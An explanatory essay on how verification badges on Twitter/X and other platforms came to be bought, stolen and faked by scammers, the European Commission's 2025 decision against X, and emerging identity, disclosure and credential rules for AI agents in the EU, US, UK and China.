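# Verification badges, scammers and identity rules for AI agents

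## What a verification badge claims, and what rules for AI agents would add

A verification badge is a symbol that a social platform shows beside an account name to indicate that the account has passed some check. The best known is the blue check mark that Twitter (now X) introduced in 2009 to help people tell real celebrities from impersonators. Twitter meant it to establish authenticity, meaning that the account belongs to whoever it names. Many people also took it as a trust mark, a visible sign, such as a padlock or a seal, that people treat as a reason to trust its holder. Fraudsters have exploited that trust by buying, stealing and imitating badges.

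AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as posting, messaging or paying, with little step-by-step direction. In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew wide attention. Fortune (2026) reported that it had more than 1.6 million registered agents in the first week of February, but researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database, or roughly 94 agents per owner. Gal Nagli of Wiz obtained user credentials without logging in, which would have let him pose as any agent on the site. He said nobody could verify whether a given post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. In March, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was acquiring Moltbook, according to DW (2026).

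Lawmakers and standards bodies have started to work out what an AI agent should have to disclose or prove. A required AI label, or a verified identity for every agent, could end up like Twitter's blue check. Whether it does depends partly on what Twitter checked before giving out the mark, and on what people thought it checked.

### How the blue check began

At first, Twitter suspended or deleted fake accounts only after someone complained. In spring 2009 Tony La Russa, manager of the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team, sued the company over an account in his name that joked about drunk driving and the deaths of two Cardinals pitchers. Twitter took the account down only after receiving the suit, according to ABA Journal's *Cards' La Russa Announces Twitter Settlement, Site Denies It on Blog*. In Twitter's June 2009 post *Not Playing Ball*, co-founder Biz Stone called the suit close to frivolous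 and announced an experiment with "Verified Accounts", which would go beyond "simply removing impersonation accounts once alerted".

People who worked on the product remember its origin differently. In Data & Society's *A Working History of the Verified Internet* (2024), they say the real cause was Oprah Winfrey, who joined Twitter in front of a live studio audience that April. Celebrities were arriving quickly, and some, including Ashton Kutcher and Britney Spears, had hundreds of impersonators each. Marking the one genuine account was easier than hunting down all the others. Both stories agree that takedowns came too late to deal with impostors, which *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also gives as the reason for the programme.

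Twitter was careful at first about how much the seal meant. In an announcement quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), it explained that it had been in contact with the person or organisation but had not verified "who, exactly, is writing the tweets". An account without the seal was not necessarily fake. Stone suggested another way to check an account, by looking for a link to it on the person's official website.

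The conditions for a badge later hardened into a written test. By 2021 an account had to be "authentic, notable, and active", and Twitter's *About Verified Accounts* set out each part:

- For authenticity, the applicant confirmed their identity with a link from an official website, a photo of a government identity document, or an official email address.
- For notability, the account had to belong to a prominent person or brand. A company, for instance, had to meet two of three conditions: a place in public indices such as a stock exchange or a stable Wikipedia article, three or more featured references in qualifying news outlets within six months, or a follower count in the top 0.05% for its region.
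- For activity, the holder had to have logged in within six months, confirmed an email address or phone number, and (with some exceptions) gone six months without a lockout for breaking Twitter's rules.

Other platforms copied both the idea and the symbol. In May 2013, Facebook launched "a small, blue check mark" for celebrities, journalists, officials and popular brands (Capra, Chung and Swope, *Verified Pages and Profiles*, 2013). Xiao and colleagues date Instagram's badge to 2014 and TikTok's to 2019. Most of the programmes they list required accounts to be prominent in some way as well as authentic. Government agencies used the badges too. A Facebook search for the Central Intelligence Agency returned many accounts, only one of them run by the agency. *Facebook Increases Public Service Verification to Improve Citizen Engagement* (2014), a post on a US government website, told citizens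 that they could now identify the real one by its blue check.

### This is the person, this person matters, this person is honest

Someone who sees a blue check can conclude that the account belongs to the named person, that this person matters, and that this person is honest. Twitter checked identity with documents, links or email addresses. It judged whether the person mattered by press mentions and follower counts, which measure little besides fame. It never tested honesty, though it did require a recent clean record under its own rules and barred certain accounts, such as those that bought and sold followers. A swindler who used their real name, had some press coverage and kept a clean record on Twitter could have met every condition.

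The distinction between authenticity and honesty is central to this subject but easy to miss, because the two often go together. A border officer who confirms that a traveller is the person in the passport has not learned whether the traveller pays their debts. The check is still useful because, if the traveller turns out to be a thief, the police know whom to look for.

Twitter's verification confirmed only who controlled an account at the time of the check, so a thief who later took over the account would also get its badge. Xiao and colleagues leave account takeover out of their threat model for verification (the attacks that a safeguard is supposed to stop). Twitter's early warning that it had not verified who was writing the tweets covers a milder version of this problem, in which a celebrity's assistant writes them.

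Twitter helped turn the verification badge from a mark of identity into a mark of quality. Its help page *FAQs about verified accounts*, from about 2013, gave authenticity as the badge's purpose but added that the badge helped users find "high-quality sources of information". Verified users also got extra features, such as better filters for replies and longer videos. The technology writer Anil Dash, whose account Twitter verified in 2012, argued that these extras overloaded the badge and made it look like membership of a private club. He adds in *Verifiably True* (2021) that most of the features later went to everybody.

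The badge's scarcity also contributed to the confusion. Only 297,776 accounts had the badge in July 2018, according to *What sets Verified Users apart?* (Paul, Khattar and colleagues, 2019), which says its rarity and visual prominence led users to conflate authenticity with credibility. Who held the badge probably mattered as well. *Elites Tweet?* (Paul, Khattar and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of the same population, found that the language of journalism was common in verified users' profile descriptions, and concluded that being a leading journalist at an English-language outlet was one of the surest routes to a badge. If a large share of the badges that people see belong to reporters and public agencies, it is understandable to associate the badge with reliable information. Surveys disagree on how many users actually made that association.

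Twitter paused general verification in November 2017, after it had given a badge to Jason Kessler, an organiser of the far-right Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville. Twitter said it had meant the badge to authenticate identity, but people read it as "an endorsement or an indicator of importance" (statement reproduced in SiliconANGLE's *Amid controversy, Twitter hits the pause button on account verifications*, 2017). Its complaint about being read as indicating importance was a little odd, since Twitter had been choosing prominent people for badges from the first day.

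Twitter then began to remove badges from accounts that broke certain policies, starting with high-profile white supremacists. As Techdirt notes, this turned the badge into a tool of content moderation. It also made it more reasonable to read a badge as an endorsement, because if a company removes badges for bad conduct, a badge still in place suggests that the company has no serious complaint about its holder.

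In 2018 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, proposed the opposite remedy, letting everyone verify. A badge that anyone could get would show identity without suggesting importance. His product director, David Gasca, said that users took the check to mean that Twitter stood behind a person, "which is not what we meant" (Barron, 2018, *Twitter Wants to Verify All Users as a Way to Prove Identity*). But Twitter kept the notability test when it reopened applications in 2021, and in 2022 it began selling the blue check without requiring proof of identity. The Data & Society researcher, who has studied badges at fifteen companies, concluded from interviews with badge holders that the check's meaning had never been stable for anyone.

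### Three kinds of rule for AI agents

A few terms help compare badges with the rules now under discussion. A signal is anything observable that is more common among one kind of sender than another, so it gives some evidence of which kind a sender is. The issuer grants a badge or credential and can revoke it, meaning withdraw it early. The relying party is the person, merchant, platform or program that acts on the badge or credential. For the old blue check, Twitter was the issuer and the person reading the tweet was the relying party.

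An AI agent adds two more roles. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the operator is the person or company that runs it. Suppose a woman asks a travel company's agent to book her a flight. She is the principal, the travel company is the operator, and the airline that accepts the booking is a relying party. If the booking turns out to be fraudulent, the airline will want to know about both the woman and the travel company.

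The lightest rule is AI disclosure, a notice that one is dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Some law enforcement systems are exempt. This notice alone does not identify who is behind the software. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The guidelines cover AI bots on social networks, but not background calls between machines whose output is not intended to reach a person.

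An agent can name its principal, but a dishonest operator can have it give any name. A rule of verified identity addresses this by requiring an issuer to check who the operator or principal is, much as Twitter once checked authenticity by looking at driving licences.

The remaining approach relies on agent credentials. An agent credential is a digitally signed statement about an agent, its operator or its principal. Software can check it, so the relying party does not have to rely on an impression formed from a symbol. Unlike a badge, it can also state what the agent has permission to do. A signed record of that permission, with limits such as amount, payee and expiry, is called a mandate.

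The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project under way on identity and authorization for AI agents. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), separates several tasks that a single check mark would combine: identifying an agent so that a system can tell it from a human user, authorizing what it may do, and linking it to the specific user it acts for. For authorization, Booth, Fisher and colleagues look to existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, under which a server issues a token that grants access to particular resources. They leave open the question of how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. The initial effort covers agents inside organisations and sets aside external agents from untrusted sources, so it usually wouldn't cover a stranger's agent on a social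 network or at a shop's checkout.

In practice the approaches overlap. A credential can carry a verified identity, and a platform can show a badge whenever a credential passes the software check.

### How much a badge tells you

An invented example shows when a badge is useful. A platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 950 are honest and 50 are scams. A user who picks an account at random gets a scam 5% of the time, which is the base rate. In this example, 10% of the honest accounts have a badge, and the share of scams that get one varies.

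| Scams that hold a badge | Badged honest accounts | Badged scams | Scams among badged accounts | Scams among unbadged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 0.5 (on average) | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 95 | 20 | 17% | 3.4% |

In the top row, a user who deals only with badged accounts cuts the risk to about a tenth of the base rate. In the middle row, the badge carries no information. In the bottom row, accounts without a badge are safer than those with one. Of the 115 badged accounts, 20 are scams, so a user who trusts the badge runs more than three times the risk of one who ignores it.

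In general, let *b* be the share of all accounts that are scams, *s* the share of scams that hold a badge, and *h* the share of honest accounts that hold one. Then

share of badged accounts that are scams = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*h*)

This is easier to see in odds. Before we check for a badge, the odds that an account is a scam are *b* to (1 − *b*), here 1 to 19. Seeing a badge multiplies those odds by *s*/*h*. In the top row, *s*/*h* is 0.1, so the odds fall to 1 to 190. In the bottom row, it is 4, so they rise to 4 to 19.

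The ratio of the two holding rates therefore determines how informative the badge is. Making the badge rarer does not help by itself, because halving both rates leaves the ratio unchanged. Signal erosion is the rise of this ratio towards or past 1, as dishonest accounts obtain the badge nearly as often as honest ones, or more often. A user's safety also depends on the base rate. If half of the accounts that send strangers investment tips are scams, an account with the good badge in the top row still has a 9% chance of being a scam.

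The 20 badged scams in the bottom row could all be operating under their real names. The issuer would then have identified them all correctly, but the badge would still be a warning sign about honesty. A badge can have a very good ratio for impersonation and a very bad one for fraud, so it matters which of the two a rule is meant to prevent.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. If every agent carries a mandatory AI label, honest and dishonest agents hold it at the same rate, so it gives no information about honesty. That is fine as long as nobody treats the label as a sign of honesty. If dishonest agents leave it off, their accounts look human. For verified identity and credentials, the ratio between the rates for honest and dishonest agents depends on how much harder it is for a scammer than for an honest operator to get one, and on how fast the issuer revokes those it should not have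 granted.

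## How scammers came to use verification badges

Scammers get verification badges in four ways. They buy one from a platform that does not check who they are, take over a genuine account that already has one, buy such an account from someone else, or fake the symbol. A measure that blocks one of these methods often does not stop another. Buying from a platform is the best documented method, because Twitter began selling badges on a known date and a regulator later investigated the practice.

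### Buying a badge from the platform

Elon Musk completed his takeover of Twitter on 28 October 2022. Four days later he dismissed the old badge as a "lords & peasants system" and promised the blue check to anyone for $8 a month. The check went on sale on 9 November as part of a subscription called Twitter Blue, and buyers did not have to prove who they were.

Impersonators bought the badge at once. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), a ruling against X under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), includes early cases of accounts impersonating Donald Trump, Rudy Giuliani, LeBron James and the games company Valve. The best-known impostor posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. According to Xiao and colleagues, patients and healthcare providers reacted with hope and confusion, and Twitter took about eight hours to remove the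 account.

Eli Lilly's market value fell by billions of dollars in that time, on unusually heavy trading. Xiao and colleagues say it is difficult to establish that the fake tweet caused the drop, though people often retell the story that way. They also describe the tweet as partly satire about the price of insulin. The most famous abuse of a purchased badge wasn't a swindle, since the impostor asked nobody for money, but it showed that a stranger who paid $8 could pass for a drug company for eight hours.

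Twitter stopped selling the badge on 11 November, after two days. Before the launch, several Twitter teams had written a long document on how people could abuse the feature, and a former employee told the European Commission that the document had reached the relevant decision-makers. When sales resumed on 12 December, a buyer needed a confirmed phone number, an account at least 90 days old and a profile without recent changes. Twitter later cut the minimum account age to 30 days. These conditions make quick impersonation harder, but they don't establish who the buyer is.

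In April 2023 Twitter also began removing the old badges from holders who did not subscribe. After that, users could infer little from a missing badge, because the real celebrity might have declined to pay.

Scammers then began using the badges to defraud people for money. The European Commission cites a case in which a customer of a travel booking service complained on X about a missing refund, addressing a fake account that looked like the company's official one. The account had a blue check, and its owner tried to defraud the customer. A purchased badge is useful for this kind of fraud because people who complain in public reveal which company they expect to hear from. The Commission also cites six analyses that an independent researcher published between May 2023 and May 2024. One describes badged accounts that posted cryptocurrency spam disguised as advertisements, often with links to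 obscure projects.

A reasonable argument for charging is that someone who runs 10,000 fake accounts would have to pay about $80,000 a month to put a badge on all of them. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that raising the cost of an account can work against some kinds of spam, but not against actors who don't care about the cost, such as governments that interfere in elections. The fee is also unlikely to deter a con artist with a single convincing account, who pays $8 a month and needs only one victim.

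### Who gained badges after the change

Twitter's change gave researchers a natural experiment. Xiao and colleagues took a random sample of 15 million English-language tweets from October 2022 and checked whether the accounts that posted them had badges in November, just before the new rules, and again in January 2023. (Their abstract gives the second date as January 2022, evidently a slip.) They followed 2.85 million accounts across the change.

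Accounts that posted conservative political content, praised Musk or promoted cryptocurrencies gained blue checks disproportionately. The first two patterns probably reflect little more than support for the new owner. Xiao and colleagues read the cryptocurrency result as a sign that some buyers were strategically exploiting the public's misunderstanding of the badge, a misunderstanding that their concurrent survey had found to be common.

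That reading is plausible, but the data don't confirm it. Promoting a cryptocurrency is not fraud. From December 2022, Twitter also sold the badge together with higher placement in search results and replies, so a promoter may have subscribed to reach more people rather than to get the badge.

The sample also covers only accounts that tweeted in English in October 2022, so it misses any that scammers left dormant until the badge went on sale. The absence of new accounts matters less, because the 90-day rule kept most of them from qualifying before the second count. The study shows which kinds of account were quick to buy the badge, but not what share of scams involved one, then or later.

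### Taking over an account that already has one

On 15 July 2020, intruders phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the company's IT department and tricked some of them into giving up their login details. The intruders then used Twitter's internal tools to seize the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Apple and others, and posted promises to double any bitcoin that people sent them. Twitter said the intruders targeted 130 accounts and tweeted from 45. New York's Department of Financial Services, which investigated, said they took more than $118,000.

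Twitter had verified those celebrities correctly. Obama's account did belong to Obama, and a stricter identity check would have confirmed it. To contain the attack, Twitter stopped verified accounts from tweeting for several hours.

In later cases, attackers did not need access to the platform's own tools. In January 2024 someone took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and falsely announced that the agency had approved bitcoin funds for trading. The account carried the grey check that X gives to government bodies. The price of bitcoin jumped by more than $1,000, then dropped by more than $2,000 after the SEC denied the news. The SEC said the attacker had gained control of the phone number linked to the account. A confirmed phone number is also one of the conditions for X's blue check. In 2026 hijackers also took over Microsoft's X account.

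An identity check at enrolment, however strict, cannot stop account takeovers, because they happen later. If the issuer on the invented platform from the previous section never made a mistake, all 95 badges would go to honest accounts. If thieves then seized two of those accounts, 2.1% of badged accounts would be scams. A stricter check might even make matters worse, because people would trust the badge more, making a stolen one more valuable. The thief also gets the account's followers and history, which a newly bought account lacks.

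Xiao and colleagues compare badges to website certificates, the digital documents behind the browser padlock. A certificate can be valid while an intruder controls the site. They don't expect verification to prevent account takeovers, which is fair, but users can't tell that from looking at a badge. Better login security, fresh checks when an account behaves oddly, and fast revocation help against takeovers. After a takeover, a record of the holder's identity helps the platform decide whom to give the account back to.

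### Buying an account, or faking the symbol

Because a badge stays with the account when it is sold, badged accounts are worth trading. In early 2024 the security firm CloudSEK reported that sellers on criminal forums were offering X accounts with the gold check meant for companies. Researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre in Riga that studies influence operations, found a market in ready-to-use inauthentic advertising accounts and bought some for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. Their purchases are good evidence that sellers deliver what they advertise, though they involved advertising accounts and not badges. It is much less clear how many badged accounts are sold.

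X partly defends against bought accounts by refusing the badge to accounts that have recently changed their name, photo or handle, and by reviewing subscribers again after some profile changes. These checks make it harder for a scammer to buy a gardening account and rename it as a bank, but they do less to stop a buyer who keeps the account's name. The minimum age for a badge may also have made older accounts more attractive to scammers, who can buy one to skip the wait.

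Faking the symbol takes the least effort. A user can type a check-mark character after their name or paste a picture of the badge into a profile image. Twitter's rules of about 2013 threatened permanent suspension for putting the badge in a profile or background photo, which suggests people were doing it. A platform can search its own pages for such fakes, but it has no control over a doctored screenshot in an email or a chat. Stricter identity checks and revocation don't help, because the issuer never granted a badge.

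The European Commission has accused X itself of keeping the look of Twitter's old verification badge after dropping the checks behind it, which is close to imitation.

### What the Commission found

The Commission adopted its decision on 5 December 2025 but did not publish it. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released the text at the end of January 2026, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). The decision's chapter on badges applies Article 25(1) of the DSA, which forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

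The main evidence is a comparison of screenshots, which shows that the badge X sells to subscribers is virtually the same as the 2009 badge. Clicking on it opens a window with phrases such as "This account is verified". Since September 2023, subscribers have also been able to choose to confirm their identity with a government document. Their accounts then get a line with the phrase "has been ID verified", so only the letters "ID" distinguish an account whose owner showed a document from one whose owner only paid.

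The requirements for the badge had changed far more than its appearance. Twitter had required an account to be authentic, while X requires it to be "non-deceptive", which rules out blatant impersonation but allows anonymous and fictional accounts. The European Commission gives a verified account named after Donald Duck as an example.

X said that people reviewed every application to some degree. The Commission estimated how long they could have spent on each one, using the number of reviewers and applications over about five months from late August 2023. If reviewers did nothing else, they had an average of 53 seconds per account working 40 hours a week, or 79 seconds working 60. The time could have varied widely around that average, since a reviewer might pass an obscure hobbyist in seconds and spend ten minutes on a supposed bank. But the time mattered less than what reviewers were checking,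 because looking longer for signs of impersonation would not have proved who an applicant was.

The Commission counted three clicks from the timeline, where people usually see the badge, to an explanation of what it meant. Users had to open the account's page, click on the badge and then follow a "Learn more" link. The help page listed the new conditions, but the Commission objected that it did not meaningfully explain how much they differed from what people understand by a verified account.

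In an August 2023 risk assessment, X acknowledged that some users might wrongly think it had verified subscribers' identities, and that subscribers' accounts might unduly influence those users' civic beliefs. Yet it told the Commission that it had done no research on how users understood the blue check.

### Paid reach

X also gave priority to subscribers' replies, with a larger boost on more expensive plans. The European Commission objected that X did not tell other users when a reply ranked highly because its author had paid. It noted that in July 2023 France's campaign finance regulator had decided to bar candidates from using the boost in the six months before an election, because it considered the boost a form of undisclosed advertising.

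Consumer advocates think the extra reach that X sells to subscribers does more harm than the badge. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argue that X boosts a public institution and a cryptocurrency scammer alike if both pay the fee. They say posts with paid reach can count as promotional content and should then carry an advertising label. X treats them as ordinary posts, so they do not appear in the public ad library that the DSA requires, and outsiders cannot check who is paying to reach whom.

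When it introduced the priority, Twitter gave the opposite reason, saying it would "help lower the visibility of scams, spam and bots". Either side could be right, depending on who holds the badges. Return to the platform with 950 honest accounts and 50 scams, and suppose that it shows posts from badged accounts ten times as often as the rest:

| Scams that hold a badge | Scam posts among all posts seen, no boost | Scam posts among all posts seen, tenfold boost |
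|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 5% | 11.3% |

If few scams have badges, boosting badged accounts makes users less likely to see scams. But if scams are four times as likely as honest accounts to have a badge, the boost more than doubles how often users see them. Twitter's reasoning therefore holds only if the fee or its checks keep scammers from getting badges.

BEUC offers little data on which row X is in. It says that nearly all the accounts promoting easy crypto money in a user's main feed have the blue check. Even if that is right, it would overstate how many scams hold badges, because badged accounts get a boost that makes them more likely to appear in the feed. BEUC also gives the price as "from $3 a month" in July 2026. That may be the price of the cheapest plan, which did not include a blue check when the Commission described the plans in its decision. But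 even $8 is trivial next to the proceeds of one successful investment scam.

### How X defended itself

X raised ten defences. The most important was that users already knew what the badge meant from press coverage, X's own announcements and its help pages. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had said something similar in an early note, where it called the explanation transparent and expected some public awareness. The European Commission answered that the coverage was mostly in English and had largely ended by early 2024, while X had more than 100 million users in the EU and people were still joining.

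X then tried to address the language problem. From May to September 2025 it showed users a banner about the badge, translated into every language of the European Economic Area, and counted more than 90 million unique impressions. The Commission replied that each user saw the banner only once, that it ran for a limited time, and that the misleading design was still in place. This seems right about future users, but the Commission cites no measurement of what people understood after seeing the banner. Such a measurement could have strengthened or weakened this argument more than any other X made.

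X also attacked the evidence. The Commission had not tested how the average European user read the badge, and its main survey was Xiao and colleagues' study of 299 Americans, conducted within months of the change. The Commission replied that the survey had since passed peer review, and that no consumer test is necessary when a practice is obviously deceptive, as it is to call an account verified when nobody has verified it. X also complained that the Commission had ignored research on whether people find verified accounts more credible. The Commission called that research irrelevant because its case concerned identity, not the truth of what account holders post. Since its decision was about authenticity, the Commission didn't need to show that badge holders were dishonest or that users took them to be honest.

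X also argued that the old system had failed. Twitter had paused it in 2017, and in 2021 had halted a wider roll-out after heavy demand and after verifying some fake accounts. The Commission said it had never claimed the old programme was free of error, only that Twitter had made a good-faith effort to check people. The 2021 episode arguably hurts X's case, because the company held back badges when it could not check applicants properly.

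X said that the new policy was meant to reduce fake accounts. The Commission doubted this but argued that it would make no difference even if true. A subscription might make fakes less common among badged accounts, but "This account is verified" means more than that the account is less likely to be fake. By this reasoning, X could have lost even if it had shown that scam accounts were less likely than honest ones to have a badge.

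Finally, X argued that the law was vague, that the Commission had issued no guidelines on it, and that Brussels was trying to dictate how a private company verifies its users. The Commission replied that the DSA did not oblige X to verify anyone. Its proposed remedies fit that answer. They call on X to:

- stop describing users as verified when no reliable verification has taken place;
- explain the badge more prominently and directly in the interface;
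- stop boosting badged accounts in a misleading way;
- announce and promote these changes to users.

X could apparently go on selling a mark to anonymous subscribers, provided that users could see it was only a subscriber's mark.

One of X's objections was that companies will write less candid risk assessments if regulators quote those assessments against them. The Commission responded that ignoring the assessments would turn them into a formality. Both effects seem real, and a company that notices users misreading its trust mark will have a reason to leave that out of its assessment.

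### The fine, the appeal and the remedy

The badge accounts for €45 million of the €120 million fine. The rest is for X's advertising library (€35 million) and for obstructing researchers' access to data (€40 million). The European Commission imposed the fine jointly on two X companies, their parent X.AI Holdings and Musk. It treated the newness of the DSA as a mitigating factor.

X paid the fine in March 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026), but continued to contest the decision. The X companies (T-114/26) and Musk (T-121/26) have each brought a case before the EU's General Court. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene on their side. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), this is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement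 action to reach that court.

The department says that the Commission overreached by pursuing American companies outside its jurisdiction and by looking through the corporate structure to Musk and his unrelated businesses. These stated objections have little to do with blue checks, so if the judges agreed with them, X or Musk could win without any ruling on whether the badge deceived people. The next day, the Commission said it was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

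The remedy for the badge is being handled separately. The decision gave X 60 working days to say what it would change and 90 to end the infringement. X submitted its proposals in March, and a Commission spokesman said officials would "carefully assess" them but gave no details, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026).

In July the Commission accepted a separate plan from X, which covers the advertising library and researchers' access to data but not the badge (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Thirteen days later, BEUC still described the blue check as a tool that bad actors could "rent by the month".

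## The case for checking identity properly

One explanation for what went wrong at Twitter is that the company kept the badge but stopped checking identity. The fake Eli Lilly account got its badge once anyone could buy one for $8 without proving who they were, and the European Commission's decision against X centers on the same missing check. People who take this view want platforms to check identity again and to include AI agents, so that every agent that posts, messages or pays is linked to a confirmed person or company.

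The record supports checking identity properly, though not conclusively. Around the end of 2022, Twitter dropped the identity check and the notability test, began charging for badges, and soon gave badge holders extra reach. Because these changes came so close together, nobody can say how much of the later fraud came from the missing identity check alone. The old system also verified some fake accounts, and it did not stop the hijackers of July 2020.

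An identity check keeps impostors out and leaves a record of whom to pursue. The record matters for agents because an agent cannot pay a fine or appear in court, and banning it achieves little if its owner can start another a minute later. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products, that an agent has no legal personhood, so its identity has to derive from a person or organisation.

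He, Shan and colleagues (2026) take this argument furthest in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They compare four ways of holding agents to account: watching what they do, publishing their track record, restricting them in advance, and tracing a harmful action to a legal person. They consider all four useful but say that only tracing gives a victim a legal remedy, because one can watch an anonymous actor "in perfect detail and still have no defendant". They have a stake in the answer, since the first author, He, founded a company that helped to build China's identity system for agents, and most of his co-authors work for institutions that run it.

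### What a video selfie shows

On 24 July 2026 Meta announced a free badge for adults on Facebook. According to Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026), a user gets the badge by recording a short video selfie, which Meta compares with the photos already on the profile. The account must also be in good standing under Facebook's rules against fraud and deception. The badge appears on profiles and in Marketplace, Dating and Groups, and Meta plans to add it to posts in the feed.

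If the comparison works, it shows that someone with the face in the profile photos sat in front of a camera. That helps against swindlers who use a stranger's pictures to court people on dating sites. It does not verify the user's name, because the user supplies both images. A swindler using a false name and their own photos would pass. Meta's free badge therefore relies on a weaker check than its paid badge, for which Meta has asked for a government identity document that matches the profile's name and photo.

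Meta says that the free badge does not guarantee that its holder is trustworthy. But the badge also means that the person "meets our trust and safety standards", which mixes identity with good conduct, much as Twitter did when it took badges away from extremists.

Meta presents the badge as a response to AI, which makes profiles and messages easier to generate. But a user verifies only once, so someone who passes the selfie check could hand the account to an AI agent the next day. A buyer on Marketplace would still see a badge meant to show that a real person runs the account.

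### Optional verification in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest platforms to let users verify their identity and to offer adults a filter that hides unverified users. On 10 July 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, placed Facebook in the category of platforms with these duties and opened a consultation on draft guidance for meeting them. Meta announced its badge two weeks into the consultation, which ran until 2 October.

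Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, written for the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, used the new badge to test the draft. They welcome the fact that it is free and visible. Their complaints about the check itself are that Meta:

- compares two likenesses supplied by the user, with no independent source;
- does not explain how it would detect synthetic faces;
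- sets no stated limit on how many accounts one face can verify;
- mentions no fresh check at intervals, or when a profile's details change.

Babbs and Stewardson nevertheless conclude that the badge would arguably satisfy much of Ofcom's draft. The draft largely measures a scheme against the purpose the platform chose, so a vague purpose is easy to meet. It says only that schemes should check more than one attribute "in most cases", and it encourages platforms to record how they applied the guidance but doesn't require it. Babbs and Stewardson think the badge is most likely to fail on reliability, where the draft is most detailed. They want Ofcom to set its own safety objectives and an objective standard for how robust a check must be before an account can pass the filter.

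The filter that shows only verified accounts deserves particular attention, because a scammer who passes a weak check reaches people who believe they have shut scammers out. But if a demanding check put off nine in ten honest users from getting verified, the filter would hide them along with the scammers.

### IDs for agents

The idea of giving each AI system an ID goes back to Chan, Kolt and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They propose attaching an ID to a particular instance of a system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to aircraft identifiers, which identify one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other planes of the same type. Parties dealing with an AI system could use its ID to look up whether it has certain safety certifications, whom to investigate after an incident, and whom to contact to shut it down. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think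 IDs are most warranted where a system can have large effects, for example by making financial transactions or contacting real people.

An ID of this sort could serve much of its purpose without naming the user, as long as it named a company that knew who the user was. Later proposals differ mainly in who learns the user's identity. He and colleagues describe commercial products that register every agent, tie it to a verified person or organisation and let the company running it see everything it does. Other schemes, called "Know Your Agent", publish an agent's owner and reputation so that anyone dealing with it can decide whether to trust it. Researchers have also extended existing login standards to record which person delegated a task to which agent.

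Everyday practice is far behind these proposals. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. When ten agents share a key, a log of its use cannot show which agent made a payment, let alone who asked for it.

### What is in force in China

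China is building identity for agents into its national infrastructure, but most of it is still voluntary. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued what Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as implementation guidelines. The guidelines call on officials to "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which falls far short of requiring registration. They are stricter for sensitive sectors, in which regulators decide where agents may operate and impose filing, testing and recalls.

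In June the national standards body released the GB/Z 185-2026 series, seven documents on how agents should connect with one another. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider verifies an agent, gives it a unique code, and issues credentials that the provider can later suspend or revoke. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The state broadcaster, 央视新闻, calls the codes identity cards for AI in the headline of *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) and reports that the first batch went to more than 2,000 agents in key industries.

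The seven documents are guidance, but SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a briefing for European companies and standards bodies, reports that China plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot tests. All agents operating in China, including those of foreign companies, might then need a Chinese code. In November the People's Daily website also reported that agents preinstalled on phones will need certification (人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了*, 2026).

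### Keeping the agent and the person apart

A code shows which agent acted, but someone still has to know whose agent it was. He and colleagues describe a Chinese state system that ties an agent to a person without revealing that person to the businesses the agent deals with. They call the method split-knowledge binding. It works in five steps:

1. A person opens an app run by the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency. The app passes them to the Ministry of Public Security, which checks their identity and face.
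2. The ministry confirms to the Center that the person is real and sends a reference number in place of a name. Any other organisation would receive a different number for the same person.
3. The person registers an agent. The Center issues a credential stating that a verified person or company stands behind it.
4. When the agent calls a service that demands proof, it generates a fresh proof from the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps a record.
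5. If the agent does harm, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number, and then order the ministry to say whose it is.

The ministry never sees the agent, the Center never sees the name, and the business sees neither the name nor the reference number. A thief who broke into one agency would therefore get either the names or the agents, but not both. For companies, a government registry of organisations takes the ministry's place.

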